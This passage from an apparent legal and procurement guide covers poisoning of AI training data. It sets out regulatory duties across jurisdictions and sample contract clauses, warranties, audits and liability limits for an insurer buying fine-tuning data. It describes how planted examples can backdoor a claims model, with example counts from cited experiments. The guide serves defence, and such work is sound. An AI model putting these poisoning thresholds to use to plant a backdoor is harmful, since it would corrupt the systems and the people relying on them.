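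For poisoning, some of that spread may be unavoidable. Suppose D sells the same 6,000 claims to ten customers and only one of them runs a high-risk system. D has to record who wrote each claim from the beginning, because the claims will already exist by the time that customer asks. The other nine customers then get data from the same documented source. D can still protect its freelancers' identities and its working methods by giving customers only codes and letting an independent auditor see the rest.

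The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(4) to a list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The new entry covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers and a few similar roles. A company that only sells data doesn't clearly fit any of them. A regulator could therefore fine the insurer over a missing agreement but might have no power to fine A, so the insurer has more reason than A to insist on an agreement.

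The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25, and these could settle whether a dataset counts as a component.

### Open-source components

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. Recital 89 encourages, but does not require, developers of open-source components to publish model cards and datasheets.

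The exception releases the publisher from the agreement, but the company that uses the component keeps its own duties. If the insurer used an open dataset in a high-risk system, it would still have to document the data's origin and take appropriate measures against poisoning, with no right to the publisher's help. A free download isn't necessarily covered by the exception. Schnurr points out that many web services are free to use but not under an open-source licence, and the same is true of many datasets. If the insurer had used the forum dataset it refused, it would have had almost no means of meeting these duties.

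### What the base model's developer must provide

The insurer's base model falls under separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Another firm, Steptoe, confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer them. Article 53 of the Act requires the model's developer to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

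Developers use the Commission's template for the summary to list their main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the domains that contributed the most content, generally the top 10 per cent. A buyer can use the summary to question the developer about its data and to see whether it trained on a source that later turned out to be bad. But an obscure site or an expired domain could hold enough poisoned documents for an attack, and the summary would probably leave it out, so a buyer can't use the summary to show that a model is clean.

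Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on the insurer's 100,000 examples uses far less.

The developer may have further duties if a customer turns its system into a high-risk one. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer, as the new provider, targeted access for testing where these are relevant to compliance. Test access could help a buyer look for a backdoor that came with the system. The developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not make this change, so a buyer should check the terms for such a statement before building anything.

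### Conditions in American public contracts

In the United States, some of the most direct requirements come from public contracts. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI it buys. Section 1513 lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks the framework must address.

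The section directs the department, so a contractor's duties begin only when the department puts the framework into its procurement rules and the contractor's agreement. The act connects the framework with the department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, so a company may well have to prove compliance through an assessment of its controls. A data supplier several steps down the chain might never deal with the department and would learn of the requirement when a larger contractor added a clause to their contract.

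The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The draft is mainly about protecting the government's data, for example by restricting its use to train models for other customers. The insurer has almost the opposite problem, which is keeping bad data out of its own model. Such a restriction wouldn't solve it, because a contractor could comply and still deliver a backdoored model.

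The draft would also make contractors responsible for the AI companies whose systems they resell or use, so its conditions may apply to firms that never sign a federal contract. Because the draft is not binding, a supplier should check whether its contract includes the clause and, if so, which version.

NIST's voluntary generative AI profile, published in July 2024, deals more directly with suppliers. It recommends that contracts specify security requirements and expectations about the provenance of content, and that they let the buyer evaluate a third party's processes. It also recommends keeping records of changes that third parties make and asking for notice of serious incidents involving third-party data. The profile recommends red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and lists data poisoning among the attacks to try, but it sets no pass mark.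 Nobody certifies companies against the profile, so a buyer that wants proof has to choose which records to request.

### China's thresholds for training data

China's rules and standards contain the most precise numbers. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which are binding and took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to train on data from lawful sources. Two national standards took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, and GB/T 45652-2025 covers pretraining and fine-tuning data.

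The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so these standards are not binding, unlike the Interim Measures. In practice they are hard to ignore, because many public services must pass a security assessment before launch and GB/T 45654 supplies criteria for it. The Interim Measures would not cover a company that used a claims model only internally, without offering it to the public.

GB/T 45654 sets thresholds at different stages:

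- Before collecting from a source, the company checks a sample. If more than 5 per cent is unlawful or harmful content, it should not collect from that source.
- After collection, the company checks again and should not train on data from a source that exceeds the same limit.
- People then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96 per cent must pass.
- Software such as keyword filters and classifiers checks at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must pass.

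The thresholds concern whether content is acceptable under Chinese law and policy. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, violations of privacy and content that endangers national security. An attacker's reply that says "pay" instead of "ask for photographs" involves none of them. If 250 of the insurer's 100,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 would include about ten. The readers would almost certainly see some of these, but would correctly pass them because they meet the standard.

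Like other percentage targets, these are far too loose to guard against poisoning. A limit of 5 per cent would allow 3,000 bad examples in A's delivery, and a pass rate of 96 per cent allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. This may be reasonable for unlawful content, since a company can filter out more of it before training and a few remaining items have little effect, but an attacker could easily plant a backdoor within these limits. The checks could still catch a crude attack whose examples are openly harmful, such as instructions for making weapons. A company could also add a question about odd phrases and unexplained decisions to the same reading exercise, at little extra cost.

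The requirements for purchased data are more useful against poisoning. The buyer needs a legally valid contract or cooperation agreement, and the supplier has to give commitments about the data's source, quality and security, with supporting evidence. The buyer must review both the data and the evidence. If the supplier can't provide the commitments and evidence, the buyer should not use the data. A buyer following this rule would have to reject batch 2. To show compliance, the buyer is expected to have the contract, the supplier's evidence and its own sampling records.

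### British, European and international standards

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The voluntary code has 13 principles for companies that develop and run AI systems. Under the code, developers should keep an audit trail that includes the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback.

The code acknowledges that a developer will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. Developers should therefore record where and when they obtained the data, including the web address for scraped pages. If researchers later report that an attacker controlled a certain website between March and May, the developer can check whether it copied that site during those months. The code also expects security testing before release and secure supply-chain processes, but doesn't prescribe a test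 for poisoned data.

In December 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, produced a European standard based on the code, EN 304 223. It has the same 13-principle structure and is equally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A company is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if it follows standards that the Commission has listed for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal. Being a European standard does not by itself create this presumption, though buyers may think it does. A supplier that offers EN 304 223 as proof of compliance should be able to show the listing.

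ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Its controls cover acquiring data, recording provenance, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify any it leaves out. An accredited auditor can certify an organisation against the standard.

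An ISO certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope, not that anyone examined the dataset on sale. A could hold a valid certificate for its software division and not know who wrote batch 2. If A presents a certificate, the insurer should ask whether its scope includes the labelling business and whether A left out the provenance control.

### The status of the joint government guides

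Two guides cited throughout the earlier sections are not binding, although they carry the names of several governments and a supplier may present them as official requirements. The NSA issued its May 2025 guidance with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is an information sheet of best practices, mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It suggests that buyers "strongly consider" requiring dataset providers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data.

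The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its supply-chain guide in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed it. The guide tells organisations to write cyber security requirements into their contracts, but lets them choose and prioritise measures based on their own risk assessments.

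A buyer can make either guide binding on a supplier by referring to it in a contract. A general promise to "follow the joint guidance" would be hard to enforce because much of the advice is a matter of judgement. The buyer should choose particular measures and write them into the contract as specific duties.

### Contract, source record or poisoning test

The table compares the instruments on the three controls that matter most to a data buyer. "Recommended" means the measure is enforceable only if a contract or another law makes it compulsory.

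| Instrument | Whom it binds, and from when | Supplier contract | Source record | Poisoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Required, though the text doesn't name datasets | Required | Measures required where appropriate; no set test |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers, since 2 August 2025 | No general duty to contract with data suppliers | Public summary required | No set test |
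| US defence act, section 1513 | The Defense Department; contractors once their contracts include the framework | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| GSA's AI clause | Contractors whose contracts include it | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Nobody; published July 2024 | Recommended | Recommended | Red-teaming recommended |
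| GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652 | Recommended standards used in official assessments, since 1 November 2025 | Expected for purchased data | Expected | No; the thresholds measure unlawful or harmful content |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt them; published January and December 2025 | Secure supply-chain processes | Expected | Security testing; no set test for poison |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification; published December 2023 | Supplier controls, unless justifiably left out | Provenance control, unless justifiably left out | No set test |
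| Joint guides of May and October 2025 | Nobody | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended; the organisation chooses the method |

Keeping a record of data sources has the widest support. The EU will require one for high-risk systems, and most of the standards and guides call for one in some form. Written supplier agreements have narrower legal backing, mainly from Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act and the Chinese rules on purchased data. None of the published texts sets a poisoning test with a pass mark. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to check for poisoning, but it lets the provider decide how.

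This probably reflects the limits of current tests as much as any reluctance to regulate. No existing test reliably finds every backdoor, so making one compulsory could encourage companies to buy a certificate and stop looking for backdoors. A duty to keep records is easier to enforce, because an inspector can pick 20 training examples and ask who wrote them.

For its household claims assistant, the insurer probably has no specific legal duty under these instruments to make A keep labellers' codes, report a break-in or replace a poisoned delivery. If it wants A to do these things, it has to put them in the contract.

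## Writing the contract with a data supplier

Supplier A's contract is due for renewal at $300,000 a year, which gives the insurer a chance to ask for terms that no law requires of A. The contract can make A disclose its sources and follow agreed security rules, let the insurer test and reject a delivery, and move part of the loss to A if an attack succeeds, though it can't detect a planted example. The clauses that work before training are probably worth more than those that pay out afterwards. Penningtons Manches Cooper, a British law firm, points out in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* that a poisoned model often has to be retrained rather than patched, so contracts, due diligence and audits are a more realistic strategy than cleaning up later.

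### Templates for a different purchase

Most published AI contract templates are for companies that buy an AI service and send their data to the seller, so the customer's lawyers worry about what the seller will do with that data. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) calls the terms on data use and training rights the most consequential in these contracts. The insurer, however, needs protection against the data that A sends to it.

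In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade group, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, for companies buying AI services. For many clauses, the toolkit gives opening wording, then weaker wording that a seller might accept and the risks of settling for it. Its warranties about training data concern intellectual property. The seller promises that it acquired the data lawfully and that its use infringes nobody's rights. A supplier could keep both promises and still deliver data containing 250 planted examples. The toolkit's definition of an AI security incident doesn't name data poisoning either. The definition's last item, "other attacks targeting AI-specific attack surfaces", might include poisoning, but the definition covers only incidents that affect the seller's AI service or model, and A sells neither.

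Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development* is a closer match, because one company provides data and the other trains a model on it. But it mainly protects the provider. The data comes "as-is", with no promise that it is accurate or complete. The parties can add provenance, certifications and security methods in an attachment, but don't have to. Only the recipient has to report security breaches. By default, the recipient must delete the data when the agreement ends, which would destroy the insurer's evidence if someone discovered a backdoor a year later. The recipient must also publish the trained model under an open-source licence, a term the insurer would have to strike out.

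The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI systems. The clauses are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, but Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that they are quickly becoming a reference for private companies too. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a lighter version for systems that aren't high-risk. The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage the origin, collection and labelling of the data, including any data it uses during the contract that may affect the system. The insurer could borrow these terms, but it would have to divide the duties, because the clauses assume that one supplier controls both the data and the training. Here, A controls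 the data only until delivery, and the insurer does the training.

| Template | Written for | Promise about training data | Main change for a data buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Property Owners Association toolkit | Companies buying AI services | Lawful acquisition, no infringement | Add promises about who wrote and changed each example |
| Microsoft's data agreement | Companies sharing data for an open model | None on accuracy or completeness, unless the parties add one | Make the provider report breaches; let the buyer keep evidence |
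| EU high-risk clauses | Public bodies buying AI systems | Managed origin and labelling; as free of errors as possible | Apply the duties to a delivery of data rather than an AI system |

### Defining a planted example

The contract needs to define poisoning, and published definitions differ enough that the choice between them could decide a dispute. Reed Smith's *Information security* describes poisoning as modifying data in transit or at rest. A freelancer who writes a bad reply from scratch modifies nothing, so A could argue that the reply isn't poisoned. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, limits the term to deliberate manipulation, but the insurer could seldom prove what an unknown freelancer intended. Penningtons Manches Cooper includes accidental corruption, so a typing error could count as poisoning.

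The insurer could use two definitions, with a lower standard of proof for holding a delivery than for claiming money. Its lawyers would have to adapt wording like this to the law that governs the contract:

> "Suspect Pattern" means a repeated feature of the examples that the Supplier cannot explain from its records, such as a phrase that nearly always comes with the same decision. "Planted Example" means an example that someone more likely than not wrote or changed to influence a model without the Buyer's agreement, whether or not anyone can identify that person.

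### Three strengths of promise

The NSA guidance suggests requiring a certificate that a provider's systems are "free from known compromised data". As with the assurances about base models, a supplier that never looked for planted examples could sign it truthfully. The certificate also covers the provider's systems, while the insurer needs a promise about one delivery, identified by its hash.

The guidance also says that curators of web datasets should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Ideally, curators and developers of large models should also attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. This last assurance is the most useful to a buyer, who can learn something from the test results even if the matter never goes to court.

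Some lawyers ask for much more. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, 2024), a template written with an American Bar Association task force, has the seller promise that its training data is "materially accurate, complete, and truthful". This comes close to a promise of clean data. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) suggests a softer promise, that the seller will test for inaccuracies and correct them.

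The three kinds of promise give different results when a freelancer has planted 90 examples in A's delivery:

| What A did | "We know of no planted examples" | "We made these checks and acted on the results" | "The data contains no planted examples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the examples and said nothing | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Never looked | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Made the agreed checks, which missed the examples | Kept | Kept | Broken |

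No test reliably finds every planted example, so A can't know whether the absolute promise, which looks best for the insurer, is true. A supplier that signs it anyway has either added the risk to its price or not thought about it. A firm as small as E probably couldn't pay if the promise turned out to be false. The promise of checks is fairer, provided the contract lists them. An auditor can verify that A had second labellers repeat a tenth of the replies, but experts could disagree about what "industry-standard checks" requires.

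A promise about known facts is still useful for incidents, as long as the supplier has to ask its own staff before making it. Ezel's *AI Training Data License Agreement*, a commercial template, limits a promise about rights and sources to the supplier's knowledge after checks that the parties describe. Absolute promises suit facts that the supplier controls, such as who wrote each reply. They are also easier to enforce, because the insurer can prove that a labeller's code is false without proving that anyone planted anything. A warranty could combine all three:

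> The Supplier warrants that (a) the code beside each example identifies the person who wrote the reply; (b) it carried out the checks in Schedule 2, acted on the results and gave them to the Buyer; and (c) after asking the staff named in Schedule 2, it knows of no Planted Example in the delivery and no incident that could have let someone add one.

A will probably object to part (a), because a freelancer might lend a colleague the login or paste in text from a chatbot without A's knowledge. As a compromise, A could replace all of that freelancer's examples at no charge and owe damages only if it skipped the agreed identity checks.

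### Sources, security and subcontractors

The description of sources tells the insurer what it is buying. A's records for batch 2 had a gap, so the clause should make it safe for A to admit one:

> Schedule 1 lists every person, company, dataset and model from which the Supplier obtained examples, and marks as "unknown" any source the Supplier cannot identify. The Supplier shall not deliver examples from a source not listed in Schedule 1.

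Supplier A may refuse to name its sources because the insurer, or a competitor, could then buy from them directly. An independent auditor could hold the names while the insurer receives a code for each source. If all five suppliers used the same auditor, the auditor could tell the insurer that A and D share an upstream source without naming it. The contract should give the insurer the right to see the name if someone finds a planted example from that source.

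A security clause should protect the data against unauthorised changes as well as theft:

> The Supplier shall give each person who can change an example a separate login, record every change in a log that none of these people can edit, and keep the hash of each finished batch on a system that none of them can access.

Bridge and colleagues warn that sellers try to offer compliance with a general framework in place of specific controls, or promise only "commercially reasonable efforts". The insurer can accept an auditor's report on A's ordinary security, such as its encryption and password rules, and still insist on the three controls in this clause, because they are cheap and a general security report may not cover them. A small supplier without a suitable log could use an outside storage service that keeps earlier versions of every file.

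The subcontractor clause is there to stop A from passing the work to a company that has promised nothing:

> The Supplier shall obtain the Buyer's consent before another company writes, labels or changes examples. The Supplier shall bind that company to the same duties and be responsible for that company's acts as for its own.

The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate* justifies the last part on the ground that the seller is best placed to check its subcontractors' work. A could reasonably reply that it can't ask permission for each of 400 freelancers. The insurer could require consent only for companies and let A hire individuals freely, provided A checks their identities. A should still be responsible for what freelancers do, or the clause wouldn't cover the people most able to plant poisoned examples.

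### Signed deliveries and acceptance

A signed manifest settles which files the contract covers:

> The Supplier shall sign a manifest that lists the name and hash of every file and the number of examples in each file. A file that is not in the manifest, or whose hash differs from the one listed, is not part of the delivery. Every correction needs a new version number and a new manifest.

A already signs its files, so it has little reason to object. E may say that its three former fraud investigators don't know how to manage signing keys. The insurer could lend E a simple signing tool, or E could send the file by one route and read its hash over the telephone to someone who knows the caller's voice. The phone call is slower, but E makes so few deliveries that the delay hardly matters.

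The acceptance clause gives the tests in the previous sections legal force. Without it, A could argue that the insurer accepted the delivery by paying for it or by copying it to a server. In many legal systems a buyer that accepts goods can lose the right to reject them, though data may not count as goods.

> The Buyer accepts a delivery only by written notice after the tests in Schedule 3. The Buyer may reject the whole delivery if it finds a Planted Example or a Suspect Pattern. Acceptance does not waive a claim about a fault that those tests could not reasonably have revealed.

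A will probably object most strongly to this clause, because a buyer who regretted the purchase could search 60,000 examples for one odd phrase and demand its money back. The contract could give A a chance to explain a suspect pattern, with an independent expert deciding if the parties disagree. Scattered mistakes could fall under a separate error limit. The insurer would have to finish testing within an agreed period and promise not to use any data it rejects to train a model intended for service. A will also want a time limit on claims for hidden faults. A reasonable limit would be, for example, one year after the last model trained on the delivery goes out of service, with a maximum of five years after delivery.

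Paying in two stages can make the clause more effective. If the insurer pays 70 per cent on delivery and 30 per cent on acceptance, A has a reason to answer questions quickly, and the insurer can withhold the 30 per cent if it rejects the data instead of having to sue for it.

### Audit, records and cooperation

An audit clause lets the insurer check whether A did what it promised. Bridge and colleagues call audit rights the main way to enforce security obligations that a customer can't otherwise verify.

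> Once a year, and after any incident that could have let someone change the data, an independent auditor may choose examples at random and inspect the Supplier's records of who wrote, labelled and changed them.

Sellers dislike visits, which disrupt work and may expose other customers' data. Bridge and colleagues list three common compromises: standard security reports, joint audits for several customers, and independent auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. They warn that standard reports may not cover risks specific to AI. A joint audit could suit A well, since one set of 20 randomly chosen examples from a shared production process would be useful to all its customers. The insurer should still keep its right to a separate audit after an incident.

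The auditor can only check records that the supplier has kept. Someone may discover a backdoor two years after the supplier delivered the data, and by then the supplier may have deleted its labellers' accounts.

> The Supplier shall keep the original files, labellers' codes, change logs and rejected examples while the Buyer uses a model trained on the delivery and for two years afterwards.

A may object that it would have to store freelancers' personal details for years. It could keep the codes and give the auditor the list that matches them to names, to be opened only during an investigation. The insurer could pay for the storage, which should cost little for text. A might still worry about an open-ended duty, so the contract could set a maximum period.

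Records alone may not explain what happened, so A's staff also have to help:

> If either party suspects a Planted Example, the Supplier shall preserve its records, make the relevant staff available and help find every related example. Cooperation is not an admission of fault.

Without the last sentence, A's lawyers might tell everyone to stay silent. A may also object to providing an engineer every time the insurer notices an odd phrase. The insurer could pay for the engineer at an agreed daily rate and recover the money if the fault turns out to be A's.

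### Proving that A's examples caused the loss

Bridge and colleagues use *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, to illustrate the legal risks of training data. A claim over a backdoor would require different evidence, because the insurer would have to show that particular examples changed the model's behaviour and that this behaviour cost the insurer money. According to the Mondaq article, attribution is harder when scraped, purchased and relabelled data comes from several sources.

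If the assistant gives bad replies on one subject, such as claims about boilers, the fault may lie in training examples about another. Penningtons Manches Cooper describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave unsafe answers to questions unrelated to code.

| What the insurer has to show | Records that help | Who holds them |
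|---|---|---|
| The examples were in A's delivery | A's signed manifest and a sealed copy of the delivery | Insurer |
| Someone planted them, or A broke another promise | Labellers' codes, change logs and results of A's checks | A |
| The model trained on them | Training log with file hashes | Insurer |
| They changed the model's behaviour | Saved code, settings and comparison models | Insurer |
| The behaviour caused the payments | Log of each claim, the assistant's reply, the model version and the handler's decision | Insurer |

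If the insurer has kept its records, they cover four of the five steps. A may first argue that one of the insurer's engineers planted the examples after delivery. The insurer can rebut this with the sealed copy, which still matches A's signature.

For the fourth step, engineers can train models with and without the suspect examples. If they find 100 in A's delivery, they train three models on the full dataset and three on the same data without those 100, using the same settings and the same three random seeds. They then give all six models claims that contain the trigger. If the first three recommend payment and the others ask for photographs, that is strong evidence that the 100 examples caused the behaviour. The evidence is weaker if the results vary between seeds.

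The test can fail to separate suppliers who delivered the same poison. In *Malice in Agentland*'s customer-service experiment, 100 poisoned examples nearly always worked and 80 almost never did. If similar numbers applied to the insurer and both A and D had delivered 100, removing either supplier's examples would leave enough for the attack, so each could say that the loss would have happened without it. Showing that A's 100 were enough alone wouldn't separate them, because D's were too. If each of the five suppliers had delivered 20, removing any one supplier's examples would leave 80 and stop nearly all the harm, so each could be said to have caused the whole loss. Courts in different countries deal with overlapping causes in different ways. The insurer could avoid the argument by writing into all five contracts that each supplier pays in proportion to the planted examples it delivered.

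A poisoned dataset like the one in *Phantom Transfer* would be even harder to use as evidence, because no single example looks wrong. The insurer might show that the whole delivery changes a model's preferences, but not that any example was planted. It would have a better claim if A had promised that people wrote every reply and the records showed that a model had written the replies.

Finally, A may blame the claims handler who approved the payments. The National Law Review suggests settling in advance how a customer's duty to review AI decisions affects the seller's liability. The insurer could agree that A owes less for a payment that a careful handler would have refused. It should resist a term that releases A whenever a person was involved. The catalogue allows A's data to be used only with a handler's review, so that term would cover every permitted use of the data.

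### Supplier A's liability

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses. In the AI templates, indemnities mainly cover claims by third parties, such as a copyright owner who sues the customer. If a fraudster uses a backdoor to get false claims paid, the insurer loses its own money and nobody sues it, so an indemnity limited to third-party claims would pay nothing. The clause has to name the insurer's own costs:

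> For each Planted Example in a delivery, the Supplier shall reimburse the Buyer's reasonable costs of investigation, replacement data and retraining. If the Supplier failed to follow Schedule 2, it shall also reimburse payments that the Buyer made because of the Planted Example and could not recover.

A may say that it is a victim too, and shouldn't pay for a crime it couldn't have prevented. The two sentences already contain a compromise, because A pays to repair the model in every case but covers the false payments only if it neglected the agreed checks.

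The limit on liability may then rule out most of what the insurer could recover. Suppose A's data leads to a loss of $1.8 million: $1.2 million in false claims, $250,000 for extra staff while the assistant is out of service, $200,000 for new data and retraining, and $150,000 for the investigation. If the contract limits A's liability to one year's fees of $300,000, the insurer bears the other $1.5 million even if it proves its whole claim.

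| Limit on A's liability | A pays at most | The insurer bears |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Three times the annual fee | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Six times the annual fee | $1,800,000 | Nothing |

The higher limits are what the National Law Review calls supercaps, which multiply the ordinary limit for particular kinds of harm. Its examples are data breaches, infringement and harm to third parties, so the insurer would have to add poisoning:

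> The Supplier's liability in each contract year is limited to one year's fees, or to six times that amount for loss caused by a Planted Example or a concealed source. No limit applies to fraud by the Supplier's directors or managers.

A could fairly object that it would be risking six years of revenue. If A thought there was a 1 per cent chance each year of a claim this large, the extra $1.5 million of exposure would cost it $15,000 a year on average, or 5 per cent of the fee. Neither side has good evidence for that percentage, so A may want a much larger price increase. A limit of three times the fee might be a workable compromise, especially if A accepts the stricter security duties in return. A would also resist unlimited liability for a dishonest freelancer, so the sample makes liability unlimited only for dishonesty by directors and managers.

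If the contract separately excludes indirect losses, the insurer can recover less than the limit. Microsoft's optional clause excludes consequential damages, including loss of profits and interruption of business. Under similar wording, A could argue that it owes only the $200,000 for new data and retraining, and the insurer would have to bear $1.6 million itself. The contract should therefore list the kinds of loss the insurer can recover.

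Liability limits based on fees protect the insurer least when the supplier is small. At A's price of $5 per example, E's 2,000 examples would cost $10,000, so a limit of one year's fees would leave the insurer with $1.79 million of the same loss. A limit of six times the fees would still be only $60,000. A fixed sum could entitle the insurer to more, but E might not have the money. Reading every one of E's examples protects the insurer more than any liability clause could.

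### Whether insurance would pay

Insurance can help a supplier pay claims that exceed its own funds. Lutz and colleagues require cyber-liability cover of at least $5 million per occurrence and $10 million a year. The National Law Review recommends technology errors and omissions cover, which is for mistakes in professional work, and cyber and media liability policies, with the customer named as an additional insured. Neither recommendation mentions poisoned training data, so the customer shouldn't assume that a standard policy covers it.

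A could ask its insurance broker to say in writing whether it is covered in three situations: an intruder changes its files, a freelancer plants poisoned examples through his own login, and an upstream source sells A data that was already bad. The first resembles an ordinary cyberattack. The second involves no break-in, and a policy may exclude deliberate acts by the supplier's own workers. The third might count as a professional mistake if A should have checked the source. A should also show the broker the indemnity before signing it, because policies often exclude liability that a company has only because it agreed to it in a contract.

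A large policy doesn't increase what A owes. If A has $5 million of cover but the contract limits its liability to $300,000, its insurance company has no reason to pay the claims insurer more than $300,000. The parties should therefore negotiate the liability limit and the amount of cover together. All of the supplier's customers also share the cover. If D sells the same poisoned claims to ten companies and its insurance company treats the resulting losses as one occurrence, $5 million would average $500,000 per company.

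Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* reports that warranties about the source, accuracy and ownership of training data are becoming more common when one company buys another. Those contracts differ from A's, though, and a clause requiring that the company had permission to use its data wouldn't protect against a planted example that its author had properly licensed.

### Ending the contract

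A termination clause lets the insurer stop buying from a supplier it no longer trusts, while keeping what an investigation needs:

> The Buyer may end this agreement, or stop buying data from one source, if the Supplier conceals a source or an incident or refuses an audit. The Buyer may keep a sealed copy of every delivery as evidence. The duties on records, cooperation and liability continue.

A may want a chance to correct a fault before it loses $300,000 a year. Microsoft's agreement allows 30 days to remedy a serious breach, which would be reasonable for a missing log or an expired certificate but would make little sense for deliberate concealment, which A can't undo. During those 30 days, the insurer should be free to stop using A's data and withhold payment for anything it hasn't accepted. A may also worry that the sealed copies will end up in a future model's training data, so the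 insurer could promise to use them only for investigations and legal claims, and to delete them when the period for making claims ends.

The right to drop one source may be more useful than the right to leave A, since replacing A would take months. The insurer could refuse all the data that came with the business A bought in 2023 and keep buying new replies from A's freelancers. It could also place a small order with a second supplier before it needs to use the clause, so that A knows the insurer has an alternative.

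## After signature: service levels, incident notices and recalls

Supplier A has signed, and the insurer now pays it $25,000 a month for about 5,000 new examples. The contract requires A to report incidents, replace bad data and help with investigations, but without deadlines, A could take six weeks to start and still comply. Service levels add standards that the insurer can measure and A must keep meeting.

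### Promises the insurer can measure

The targets in the table are illustrative, and A would probably want to negotiate most of them.

| Promise | Target | How the insurer measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Files match the signed manifest | Every file in every delivery | A program recomputes the hashes |
| Notice of a new source or subcontractor | 30 days before its first example arrives | Compare the notice with the dates in the provenance record |
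| Notice of an incident | 24 hours after anyone at A suspects that an outsider or colleague could have changed data without permission | Compare the notice with A's own incident log |
| Replacement of rejected data | 15 working days after the rejection | The replacement passes the acceptance test by then |
| Answer to a provenance query | Two working days for 20 examples | The insurer picks the examples and times the reply |

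The contract has to state when the clock starts and stops for every deadline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to make sure suppliers report incidents "upon discovery". This is a good principle, but A could argue that it discovered the tampering only when its investigation ended. Starting the clock at the first suspicion avoids most of that argument, and the first notice can be three sentences long. The duty to report should also cover incidents in which nobody has found a changed example, because a promise to report only confirmed poisoning would not have required any notice of the breach at Mercor.

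The deadline for replacing rejected data should count as met only when the replacement passes the acceptance test. Otherwise A could meet it by sending anything. The provenance query works best when run regularly, perhaps every quarter, because A then finds any gaps in its records before an investigator needs them.

Nobody can measure whether a dataset meets a target of zero poisoned examples, though a director at the insurer may prefer that target because it is simpler. If a sample of 718 from A's 60,000 examples is clean, the full set could still contain almost 250 planted ones, and even reading every example wouldn't reveal the poisoning in a dataset like the one in *Phantom Transfer*. The target would also penalise A for finding and reporting planted examples.

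### What a credit pays for

The usual penalty for missing a service level is a credit, which is a deduction from the next bill. A 10 per cent credit on A's monthly fee is $2,500. This gives A a reason to deliver on time and may roughly cover the cost of a few idle days for the insurer's engineers. But A would have to pay it every month for 60 years to cover the $1.8 million loss from a poisoned model in the contract example. The contract should state that a credit doesn't replace the insurer's other claims, or A might argue that $2,500 is all it owes.

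Credits can also discourage suppliers from reporting incidents. If A lost $2,500 each time it reported a break-in, it would save money by staying silent, so the credit should apply to late notices, not to the incident itself. Even then, $2,500 is a small penalty for hiding an embarrassing mistake. The insurer's right to end the contract over a concealed incident is a much stronger deterrent.

### Data contracts that software can read

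Engineers use the term "data contract" for a file that describes what a dataset should look like, in a format both people and software can read. *Data Contract Specification* warns that this isn't a legal contract, since the data's provider usually owns the file and nobody has to agree to it. The provider could therefore relax a term by editing a line. The insurer should keep its own signed copy of the file, and the legal agreement should prevail if the two differ.

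The Open Data Contract Standard is a common format for these files. Its current version is 3.2.0, according to Bitol, the Linux Foundation project that maintains it. A service level takes up a few lines:

```
slaProperties:
  - property: timeToNotify
    value: 24
    unit: h
```

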